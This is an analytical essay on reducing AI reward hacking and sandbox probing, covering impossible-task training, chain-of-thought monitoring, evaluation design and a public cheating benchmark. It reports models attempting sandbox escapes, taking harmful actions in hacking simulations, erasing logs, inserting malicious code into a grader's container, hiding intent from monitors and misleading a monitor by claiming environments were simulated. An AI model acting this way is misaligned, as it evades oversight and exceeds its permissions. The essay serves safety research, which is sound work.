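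The argument for concentrating on cleaner environments is that they remove the reward for probing. Anthropic considers defective environments a disproportionately large cause of misaligned behaviour, and its newer models probe less. It built simulated coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic believes that removing exploitable environments contributed to the decline, but it hasn't confirmed the cause, and the models differ in other ways.

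*Anthropic has some alignment problems* replies that no developer can remove every flaw. Reducing the share of hackable environments from 10% to 1% would be worthwhile, but models would find those that remained. A reader argues in a comment under the post that developers don't need to reach zero. If they catch and punish most attempts, and a model can't tell which environments are unguarded, cheating stops being worth the risk. Another commenter points out that a model trained this way may have learned to cheat when the incentives favour it, as they often do in real work.

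Even if every training task were solvable and every shortcut sealed, a more basic problem would remain. No rollout would earn reward for probing, but none would earn reward for stopping at an obstacle either, so this training would not teach the model how to respond to one. When the model met a dead link in real work, its response would depend on its earlier training or on persistence it learned from solvable tasks. Developers would therefore need to include some impossible tasks, with a grader that rewards the model only when it accepts the limit.

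Anthropic took ordinary training environments and added a legitimate obstacle that made the task impossible. The model earned reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because of weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and partly because employees found that version much more usable. The released version had done slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation it had seen between runs. Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

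A follow-up experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic trained a new branch from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider set of alignment environments. It then scored each model from 1 (best) to 10 on how badly it twisted rules or evidence to justify carrying on. The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the new branch averaged 2.8.

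This is the best available evidence that training on impossible tasks helps, but it doesn't isolate their effect. They were only one example in a varied set of added environments, and the test measured biased reasoning instead of probing. There was also only one branch of each kind. A cleaner experiment would add only impossible tasks with a rewarded exit and compare the result with a branch that got the same number of extra solvable tasks.

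### Persistence and unexpected solutions

Training a model to stop is a drawback if users want it to persist. A model that abandons a task at the first error message would be of little use. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex problems, and points out that developers sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut.

The objection that repairs discourage initiative is strongest against rewards that depend on effort or conventional methods. Developers can instead base rewards on permission, so that a model isn't penalised for trying many permitted routes but earns no reward for using a forbidden one. Someone must then write down what each task permits, which is often the hard part. Developers can test whether they have drawn the limits too tightly by including tasks with an unusual but permitted solution. If the model solves fewer of those tasks after the repair, it has learned to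 avoid initiative as well as boundary-testing.

Anthropic employees' preference doesn't establish how large the drawback is, because the version they preferred also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. That penalty may be why it felt more usable.

### Penalties and concealment

A penalty can teach a model to hide its probing instead of giving it up. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had a second model check an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and penalised the agent when it found them. Under strong pressure, the agent stopped stating its intentions but continued to cheat. The monitor then flagged little of the cheating, and the developers lost their best means of detecting it.

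Evidence since then is mixed. The penalty that Khalifa and colleagues used also reduced cheating on problems it didn't cover, which suggests that the reduction was real. But Golechha and colleagues saw models hack while their reasoning described honest work, even though nobody had penalised the reasoning for mentioning hacks. Anthropic found it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in some of its runs. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* puts the share at several percent and reports little apparent damage so far.

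The ExploitGym agents show that models can try to hide their actions simply because they expect a check. OpenAI found that some tried to erase or alter their own message logs and insert malicious code into the grader's container. The agents described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Penalising that reasoning could have removed the clearest record of what they were doing.

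Developers can reduce the risk of concealment by penalising logged actions and leaving the written reasoning out of the reward. Some risk remains because a model can also learn which actions the monitor misses. Anthropic added a monitor for sandbox escapes to its training environments and modified the monitor to avoid rewarding evasion, but it hasn't explained how. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify whether its new reward models will read the reasoning.

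A second monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward can show whether the model is learning to conceal its probing. If the training monitor flags less probing over time but the second monitor doesn't, the model is probably learning to avoid being flagged by the training monitor. The second monitor should judge some runs without seeing the model's reasoning, which can mislead it. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because its reasoning repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

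### Checking the repair

If a model probes less on the repaired tasks, that is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the repair may have removed the opportunity to probe without changing the model's tendency to do so. The check should compare the model with one from a matched training run that kept the original flaws, using environments that neither model has seen.

These environments need flaws different from those the developer repaired, as Anthropic's three simulations of recent incidents show:

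| Simulation | Behaviour counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking task with no solution in scope | Severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding task that can't be finished inside the sandbox | Attempted escape | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified Hugging Face breach | Attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer would have cleared all three models after running only the last simulation, and would have cleared Mythos 5.1 after running only the coding tasks, even though that model took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns that these rates may be too high, because the software running the tests pushed the models towards misconduct. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

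The check should also include harder tasks, because models that almost never exploited the standard tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* exploited the harder versions more often. Pressure can have a similar effect. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which a safe method keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. OpenAI's o3 took the shortcut 2.2% of the time without pressure and 10.5% under maximum pressure. When the harmful tool also had an innocent name, the figure rose to 40.3%, although the model had been told of the consequences.

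Finally, the developer should compare both models' success on solvable tasks and count how often each wrongly reports that a task is impossible. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it takes about 770 independent runs per model to detect a fall in probing from 3% to 1%, and about 6,500 to detect a fall in success from 80% to 78%. More runs of the finished models won't show how much the result varies between training runs, which is why Anthropic dismissed the small regression in Mythos 5. A developer should therefore repeat the training itself where it can afford to.

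### What a public benchmark adds

A benchmark from outside the company offers a check that the developer didn't design. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* give these rates:

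| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread is too wide to dismiss as noise, and it shows that low rates are achievable in these scenarios. But a model with a low average over 25 scenarios can still have a serious weakness in one of them. A rate of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one and almost never in the other 24. Astra's 0.8% could come from a 20% rate in a single scenario. Investigators need the rate for each scenario to tell these cases apart.

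Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a 4.1% risk, the chance would be about 98%.

The score also measures reward hacking, so it may miss a model that searches for hidden files without gaining anything. It doesn't measure how a model behaves under conditions the scenarios don't include, such as a very long run or a message board full of other agents. It also can't show that repaired environments caused a low rate, because successive models differ in much more than their training environments.
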